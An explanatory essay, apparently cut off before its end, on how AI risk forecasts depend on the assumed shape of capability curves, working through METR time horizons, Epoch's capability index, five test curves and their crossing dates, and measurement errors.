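# Which AI risk arguments survive changes to assumptions about the shape of progress curves

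## Trend claims, threshold claims and the shapes a progress curve can take

Arguments about AI risk often rest on measurements of how fast AI improves. Researchers give successive AI models the same tests, plot the scores against release dates and draw a curve through the points. Some people extend that curve to estimate when AI will run its own research, or when it could escape human control. Others reply that progress may slow. If it does, some conclusions would no longer hold, others would predict the same events at a later date, and a few would be unaffected because they never depended on the curve.

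The most common measurement is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It therefore measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner than the expert would. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give 4 minutes for the older GPT-4.

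A trend claim is a conclusion drawn by extending a measured curve into the future. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single capability score and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. GPT-5 scored 2.65. The paper extended the trend by three years to project a score of roughly 4.4 for October 2028, a level with no special significance.

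A threshold claim is about what happens once some quantity passes a given value, whenever that is. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses one such claim, which gives no date: once AI fully automates AI research and development, progress will speed up until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

A mixed claim combines a trend claim with a threshold claim by forecasting the date when a trend will cross a threshold. For example, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

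A bend in the curve before October 2028 is enough to make the forecast of 4.4 wrong, but it doesn't affect Davidson's threshold claim, which doesn't depend on whether automation arrives in 2027 or 2045. A critic can refute the threshold claim only by showing that the consequence doesn't follow. For example, research might stay slow because experiments need scarce computing power, however good the AI researchers are. Davidson thinks this is still possible. A critic can also argue that progress levels off below the threshold, in which case the claim may be true but has no practical interest.

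A mixed claim is open to both attacks, and people easily misread the result. Suppose a forecaster predicts full automation of AI research next year and a takeover soon after, and the year passes without full automation. The forecast was wrong, and the assumed rate of progress was probably too high, but we know no more than before about what automated research would lead to. Davidson treats these two questions separately. The same METR report on AI research moved Davidson strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, but only moderately towards runaway progress afterwards.

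### Five curves and their crossing dates

"Progress may slow down" is too vague to test an argument with, so it helps to write down some curves. Let h₀ be today's time horizon, H the threshold and T the current doubling time. The number of doublings between today and the threshold is

n = log₂(H / h₀)

and the crossing date, the date at which the curve reaches H, depends on how long those n doublings take.

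This example assumes a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours on its 2026 task suite unreliable. The doubling time is slightly shorter than the about four months implied by the trend in Ho and colleagues' scores. The threshold is 167 hours, one month of full-time human work, so the number of doublings needed to reach it is n = log₂(167/16) = 3.38.

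On an exponential curve every doubling takes equally long:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T), so t = T · log₂(H / h₀)

The horizon reaches a work-month after 3.6 × 3.38 = 12.2 months.

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Let each take a fixed fraction r of its predecessor. The doublings then last T, Tr, Tr² and so on, and the sum of this geometric series gives

t = T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

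With doublings that shrink by 10% each time, r is 0.9 and the horizon reaches a work-month after 10.8 months, barely sooner than on the exponential. As n grows without limit, rⁿ goes to zero and t approaches T / (1 − r), here 36 months. Under the formula, the horizon therefore becomes infinite three years from the start, which makes this hyperbolic growth. The infinity isn't literal, since the trend must break before then. Not every superexponential curve has such a limit date. If the doublings took T, T/2, T/3, T/4 and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total would still grow without limit.

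A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. It grows fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and slows from there on:

h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

Solving for the crossing date gives

t = T · log₂[ (H / h₀) · (K − h₀) / (K − H) ]

This is the exponential's answer with one extra factor, (K − h₀)/(K − H), which accounts for the whole effect of the ceiling. If K is far above H, the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. If K equals H or lies below it, the formula has no solution and the crossing never happens. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the work-month arrives after 13.0 months, less than a month later than on the exponential. With a ceiling of 200 hours, it takes 21 months. For thresholds well above today's level, the ceiling delays the crossing by about one doubling time if the threshold is at half the ceiling,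 and by a little over three if it is at 90%.

A piecewise curve consists of segments with different growth rates, joined at breakpoints. If the doubling time is T₁ up to a breakpoint at time b and T₂ after it, then b/T₁ doublings are already done at the break, and any threshold beyond it falls at

t = b + T₂ · (n − b/T₁)

The natural candidate for T₂ is 7 months, the doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the original data from 2019 to 2025. If progress returns to that pace immediately (b = 0), reaching a time horizon of one work-month takes 23.7 months. If it does so after half a year, the time falls to 18 months.

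The last shape is a stall, in which the horizon stops growing. A temporary stall delays every later crossing by the length of the stall. A permanent one rules out every threshold above the level where growth stopped. If exponential growth stops at 64 hours, two doublings above the start, the horizon reaches that level in 7.2 months and never reaches 167 hours. A logistic curve with a 64-hour ceiling also misses the threshold, but its growth slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly.

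If the threshold is instead set higher, at 250,000 hours, reaching it from 16 hours takes 13.93 doublings. At 2,000 hours a year, 250,000 hours is 125 years of one person's work.

| Curve, starting at 16 hours | Months to 167 hours | Months to 250,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 12.2 | 50.2 |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 10.8 | 27.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,000 hours | 13.0 | never |
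| Piecewise, doubling slows to 7 months at once | 23.7 | 97.5 |
| Stall at 64 hours | never | never |

The choice between an exponential, superexponential and logistic curve hardly affects when the near threshold, a work-month, is crossed, since all three reach it in 11 to 13 months. A sudden change of pace or an early stall matters more to that forecast. For the far threshold, the choice of curve largely determines when, or whether, it is crossed. The 10% shortening that brings the near crossing forward by six weeks brings the far one forward by almost two years, and the 1,000-hour ceiling, which delays the near crossing by less than a month, prevents the far one altogether.

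Superexponential growth also shortens the time between very high thresholds. Going from 250,000 hours to 10 million, a fortyfold increase, takes another 19 months on the exponential curve and under four months on the curve whose doubling time shrinks. Someone who believes in the second curve therefore doesn't need to care much which very high threshold is the dangerous one.

A single model's result a year from now could fit any of the three curves. By then the exponential reaches 161 hours, the superexponential 230 and the logistic 141, while *Time Horizon 1.1* put the upper confidence bound for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.3 times the central estimate. Yet the exponential and superexponential reach the far threshold two years apart, and the logistic never reaches it. Results from several models would distinguish the curves better. The logistic's ceiling is the hardest part to estimate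 because, as METR notes, small differences in the early data can shift the estimate wildly.

Errors in the inputs matter too. An error in the starting horizon matters most for short-range forecasts, while long-range forecasts are more sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On the exponential, a factor of 2.3 in the starting value is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by 4.3 months however far away the threshold is. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by about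 one month for a threshold of 167 hours and about five months for one of 250,000 hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a bigger discrepancy. It compares horizons inferred from general capability scores with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the threshold that matters is a month of messy real work, a factor of 33 means five more doublings, or 18 months at the assumed pace, which is longer than the entire wait for the near threshold. Naam adds that the gap is widening. If so, real-world ability is on a slower curve, and moving the starting point isn't enough to correct the forecast.

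### What goes on the vertical axis

The curve discussed so far measures progress in hours. Other forecasts use other quantities, and the shape of a curve depends on the quantity plotted.

The main rival to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. Epoch AI lists 41 of them. No single benchmark can track progress for long, since early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The index gets around this by comparing models wherever their tests overlap. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model with capability C takes a benchmark of difficulty D and scores

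score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. When C equals D the model scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, which places two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

The S-curve in this formula describes scores on a single benchmark. Those scores always flatten near 100% because there is nothing left to score, which is not evidence of a ceiling on AI. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI sets its units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports that at the index's launch a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the work-month in the worked example is about 17 points away, less than the gap between Claude 3.5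 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the 125 work-years are about 70 points away.

Some forecasts instead plot an input called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power, on algorithms that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. Doubling has a clear meaning for effective compute, unlike for a capability score. But effective compute doesn't measure what a model can do, so forecasters who use it must also assume how much of it a given ability requires. Efficiency is also hard to observe directly. Ho and colleagues estimate its growth from their capability scores and find somewhat faster improvement than earlier work did.

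The choice of axis can make the same history look calm or explosive. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score C (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and they give the conversion

time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

which comes out in minutes. It turns GPT-4's score of 1.60 into 3.8 minutes, o3's 2.51 into 108 and GPT-5's 2.65 into 181. METR's own figures for these models are about 4, 110 and 137 minutes. (That isn't independent confirmation, since the researchers fitted the formula to METR's data.) Plot C against time and the best models climb in a straight line. Plot the horizon and the very same models trace an exponential.

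Neither picture is better justified as a measure of "real" capability. The conversion between them stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others, but it is monotone, meaning that it never reverses the order of two points. It therefore preserves the ranking of the models and the date at which a given curve passes a fixed point. On the capability axis, 16 hours corresponds to 3.10 and 167 hours to 3.74. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is a line that rises 0.052 units a month, and it goes from 3.10 to 3.74 in 12.2 months, as before.

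Statements about the size of a step do not survive the change. The step from GPT-4 to o3 was 0.91 units and the step from o3 to GPT-5 was 0.14, so the earlier step was more than six times as large. Measured in minutes, it was 1.4 times as large. On an axis in hours, every doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to reconcile with anyone's experience of a new model release.

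Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal progress, even though a logarithmic scale counts them equally. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, while elsewhere it climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A few quick doublings might mean faster progress, or just that the models are in a range where difficulty rises slowly. The ECI has a similar problem. Epoch AI describes it as a linear scale, on which a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere, but the spacing depends on the assumption that σ has the same S shape for every benchmark. A different S shape would space the models differently while ranking them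 in nearly the same order.

A forecast crossing date depends on the assumed future curve, which people usually get by extending a straight line on their own chart. On a chart of log horizon, that line is an exponential and reaches a work-month in 12 months, while on a chart in plain hours, where the horizon has just gained 8 hours in 3.6 months, it takes 68 months. The data can settle the choice in this case, because METR found that an exponential fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours. Far beyond the data, choosing a chart amounts to choosing a functional form, the mathematical shape of the curve.

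Thresholds that concern a rate also have the scale problem. Cotra describes one in the safety policy of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It is met when overall progress in capabilities goes twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, for reasons that plausibly trace back to AI's own contribution. Cotra reads METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already met this threshold. But "twice as fast" compares the sizes of steps, and these depend on the scale. Any exponential measured in hours doubles its speed each time its level doubles, while the same curve measured in log hours never speeds up. The policy's threshold therefore has a definite meaning only relative to an agreed scale, unlike a threshold such as "completes a month-long task half the time".

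### Official scenarios, and how to test an argument

Governments have begun to plan for several possible progress curves. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It is a working paper of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and doesn't represent the official views of the organisation or its members, though the OECD says it contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The scenarios are based on expert judgment and the OECD's own trial indicators of AI capability. They are not formulas, but they match the test curves fairly well. Continuation corresponds to the exponential and acceleration to the superexponential, while a slowdown could be either piecewise or logistic.

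The year 2030 is a rather close horizon for this purpose. If the worked example starts in December 2026, even the slow curve, which doubles every 7 months, doubles seven times by the end of 2030 and reaches about 2,050 hours, a full work-year. An argument that needs only month-long tasks therefore survives the slowdown, because the curve passes that length before the scenarios end. An argument that needs tasks of 125 work-years does not survive it, and even the exponential curve falls just short of that length by then.

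AI's effects can also keep growing when measured progress stalls. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* points out that even if progress slows significantly, people could still get more out of AI by finding new ways to build it into products and work. This matters for any argument about AI's effects rather than its test scores, because companies and criminals can take years to make use of an existing model.

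To test an argument about AI risk, one replaces the curve it assumes with each of the others and checks whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the test is then whether only its date changes, and by how much. The final step is to work out where the ceiling would have to be for the argument to fail. For the work-month in the example, it would have to be between today's 16 hours and 167 hours, a range of less than four doublings. For the 125 work-years, it could be anywhere in a range of almost fourteen doublings.

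## METR's time-horizon trend

The doubling time of 3.6 months in the worked example comes from METR's chart of time horizons, probably the most widely used trend line in AI forecasting. Since March 2025, estimates of that doubling time have ranged from about three to seven months, partly because the pace of AI progress has changed and partly because the estimates use different tasks and start dates.

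### From test results to a doubling time

The 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 version, are mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program marks each result as a success or a failure. Software engineers make timed attempts at the same tasks, typically about four per task. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks lack a usable human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and that METR fills these gaps with an expert's estimate. Most of the times for long tasks are estimates, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

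Each AI model then attempts the tasks, usually several times. METR records only whether it succeeds. For each model it fits a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on some other quantity, here the logarithm of the task's length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

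*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 50 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks of around 15 minutes. Together these estimates imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little more than half. On this curve, the model completes 69% of 25-minute tasks, 31% of 100-minute tasks and 17% of 200-minute tasks. Because success declines gradually with task length, the model fails many tasks shorter than its 50-minute horizon and completes some much longer ones.

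In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a new record on release, then fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The method doesn't use release dates before this step, so it doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, call the exponential growth entirely empirical and don't dispute it.

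### The doubling time so far

The seven-month doubling time comes from the first version of the paper, which noted that growth might already have sped up in 2024. By August 2025 the speed-up was easier to see. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Even so, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, short of the eight hours ryan_greenblatt had thought possible by that summer.

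In January 2026 METR removed 15 of its tasks, added 73 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, which gave new doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The seven-month figure still holds for the period it covers, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for pre-2023 models. Moving the start date to 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165 on the old tasks. Switching to the new tasks shortens it again, to 131 days, on mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks its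 tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So a reasonable change of tasks can shorten the measured doubling time by about a fifth, even if the AI models don't change.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time came up again in November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the 3.6 months and for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

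The reported doubling times give no clear sign that the trend sped up or slowed down during 2026. They shorten from seven months to 131 days to 3.6 months, but they cover different periods and tasks, and the pace reported in late 2026 matches the one the commentary had already calculated from the January release.

A forecast from that January shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting the best horizon at the end of 2026. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at roughly five hours, and the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and predicted a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after its predecessor,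 and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours, is near the top of Cotra's range.

METR's central estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon is 320 minutes. Extending it from late November 2025 to 20 November 2026 gives 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days (the long-run average), 36 hours with 131 days, and 89 hours with 89 days (the steepest recent slope). The 131-day projection came closest. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks again in between, but it counts against the other two doubling times.

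### Which curve fits

A straight line on METR's chart fits the past well, but so do several curves that give very different forecasts. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed the Time Horizon 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2 with a model like those used to score exams. It gives each task a difficulty and each AI an ability, and estimates everything jointly. Moss tried four curves for how ability changes over time. The linear curve corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, and the quadratic one to superexponential growth. The power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve is S-shaped with a ceiling.

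All four fitted the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally close to the observed ones. Moss's forecasts, given with 95% intervals, differed much more.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
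| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The saturating curve has the same general shape as the sigmoid behind the Wharton School's forecast that AI progress would level off. Moss also tried a hyperbolic curve, but the estimate of its limit date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about whether such a date exists. The fitted power law was superexponential, with no support for growth slower than exponential. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known.

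A METR researcher replied under the post that the linear curve, or a power law that bends only slightly upwards, would probably fit better with data going back to 2019. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none matched the visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Moss's dates also look later than those in the worked example, probably because Moss defines a month differently. With Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months under the linear curve, the time horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours (a month of work) in September 2027 and 730 hours (a calendar month) in June 2028. The second date is much closer to the September 2028 in the table. Moss therefore seems to count calendar time, in which case "125 years" would be 1.1 million hours, about four times the 250,000 working hours used elsewhere in this comparison.

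Results from later models don't show which curve is right. From the same starting point, a 4.3-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 8 hours in early February 2026 and 36 hours by 20 November. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 40. Both are above the exponential, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the excess is weak evidence against the exponential. The new results do rule out curves that level off below a work week.

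In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI asked a narrower question, whether progress had already sped up. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line through piecewise, quadratic and power-law curves to a hyperbola. Epoch AI compared them using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. This method guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly.

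Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines gave the best forecasts for those three, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On METR's logarithmic axis, this means growth was exponential before reasoning models arrived and faster but still exponential afterward. However, several curves that accelerate continuously forecast nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

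WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

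*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML itself and reports a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's figure since 2023, 4.3 months (131 days), is inside that interval. The horizons themselves agree much less well, with Opus 4.6 at 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

If the speed-up came from a particular change in training, how long it lasts depends on how long that change keeps producing gains. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget item much faster than its whole budget, but only while the item is small. This slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the pace was 3.6 months. There is also reason to expect progress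 to speed up further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Because four curves fit the data equally well, forecasters have to choose between them using causal arguments like these.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes only the trend's level, but one that affects long tasks differently from short ones changes its slope, which matters more for distant thresholds.

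In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found corrections that mostly change the level of METR's time horizons and hardly affect the doubling time. METR discards failed human attempts, which can make a difficult task look shorter than it is, because the engineers who would have taken longest gave up and their times aren't counted. Accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend then reaches any given horizon only one to two months earlier. Uncertainty about the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

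ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would bias the slope. Strong engineers finish sooner, so the long tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The newest models are the ones that complete these tasks, so their horizons would be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. If the recorded times for the longest tasks are half what they should be, the horizon doubled seven and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of six and a half, and the doubling time is about 13% shorter.

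Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis mostly changes the horizon estimates in one part of the chart. METR's regression assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Their estimates beat their baseline, a variant of METR's regression, on all 12 of their held-out tests. The gains came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of these models' estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. When they plotted rescaled ability estimates in place of horizons, the points fell almost exactly on METR's (R² = 0.996). The straight trend therefore doesn't depend on the disputed conversion between difficulty and minutes.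 However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that benchmark scores can do more than rank models.

Their most important point for extrapolation is that nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond the tasks METR has now. The suite they studied ends at about 30 hours. After that, difficulty could flatten for a second time or rise steeply. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI than week-long ones, a small improvement would make the horizon leap from a week to a month. If they were far more difficult, the horizon would appear to stall while the models kept improving at the old rate.

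The measurement of long tasks was already weak before the time horizon reached them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. For the rest, METR relies largely on estimates of how long people would take. In a comment on Moss's post, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

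The level is least certain at 80% success. Moss argues that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Adjusting for this gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. The statistician had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The suggested explanation for the difference was that Moss had mixed estimated task lengths with measured ones, so errors in the estimates looked like variation in difficulty. The two analyses differ by more than a factor of ten in the level. On Moss's linear curve, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for a random task. At 50% success, the dates are the same.

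### Test tasks and real work

None of these corrections addresses the possibility that the tasks are the wrong ones. The later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes three experiments with somewhat more realistic tasks. METR found little evidence of a slower trend in these experiments, but didn't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

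Time horizons can be very different outside software. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If those shorter horizons grow at the same rate as the ones for software, they are 19 to 24 months behind. For some kinds of work, task length may not predict success. METR mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes.

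In its November 2026 update, METR tried to measure work that calls for judgment by having models design new evaluations of AI and grade philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. An automated researcher would need both skills, and neither has an automatic check. The results fit Epoch AI's suspicion that the recent speed-up may be confined to work a computer can mark.

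The largest gap appears in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. Naam estimates that the best horizon on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours for 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam also compares estimates for the same models, rather than using the best model from any company, and gets fairer ratios of 33 and 41.

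Even those ratios depend on several choices. Any error in converting ECI scores to horizons directly changes the gap. The comparison also uses 80% success, where the level is least certain. And a company's records may include assignments that nobody could complete, an objection Naam takes up. If 15% of assignments are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, this lowers its 80% horizon by a factor of 3.3. To account for the whole factor of 33, 19.6% of assignments would have to be impossible, just under the 20% at which an 80% horizon stops existing. Impossible assignments probably explain some of the gap, but it would take a coincidence for them to explain all of it.

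Naam's claim that the gap is widening would matter more, because it concerns the slope. The evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But at METR's pace, the horizon doubles barely more than once in four months, so this period provides very little data for estimating a slope. There is much better evidence that the gap in level is large, and Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a shortfall on judgment-heavy work in its own data.

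### The trend under each test curve

In its paper, METR extrapolated that its trend would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In the following table, the five test curves restart at 40 hours on 20 November 2026, instead of the 16 hours in the worked example.

| Curve, starting at 40 hours | 167 hours | 250,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | September 2030 |
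| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | June 2027 | February 2029 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,000 hours | July 2027 | never |
| Piecewise, doubling slows to 7 months at once | February 2028 | March 2034 |
| Stall at 64 hours | never | never |

On four of the five curves, the one-month horizon arrives before METR's window opens. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 27 months, more than seven times its present value, for the horizon to miss mid-2031. Even a standstill of almost four years, followed by growth at the old pace, would leave enough time. A permanent stall or a ceiling below 167 hours, which is about two doublings above the current horizon, would also defeat the claim. The 125-year horizon is much less secure. Its date moves by five years between the superexponential and the piecewise curve, and any ceiling within the next twelve and a half doublings rules it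 out.

The one-month claim is also weaker for ordinary research work. If real assignments are harder by Naam's factor of 33, and that factor is the same at 50% success, the starting point is 1.2 hours and one month (167 hours) is seven doublings away. The exponential reaches one month in January 2029. The piecewise curve reaches it in January 2031, which is still inside METR's window, but only by a few months. A ceiling anywhere between 1.2 and 167 hours would prevent the time horizon from reaching one month.

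## The 2026 forecast that AI progress would level off

In February 2026, when the longest measured time horizons were a few hours, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in these horizons might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found its inflection point in the past. Eleven days later, METR published a horizon more than three times the curve's ceiling. Most of the error came from one choice that anyone fitting a curve to these data has to make.

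### One sigmoid, or two multiplied together

The paper uses the 15 models that METR counts as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its first curve is a plain sigmoid:

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had tried a sigmoid in its original paper, found an inflection point far in the future and did not pursue the idea.

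The ceiling is therefore twice the horizon on that date. The paper doesn't report γ, but the models released on either side of 6 June provide a good estimate. On its older tasks, METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 (April) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July). This puts the curve at about 103 minutes on 6 June and its ceiling at about 206 minutes, a little under three and a half hours.

The second curve treats a model's ability as the product of two technologies:

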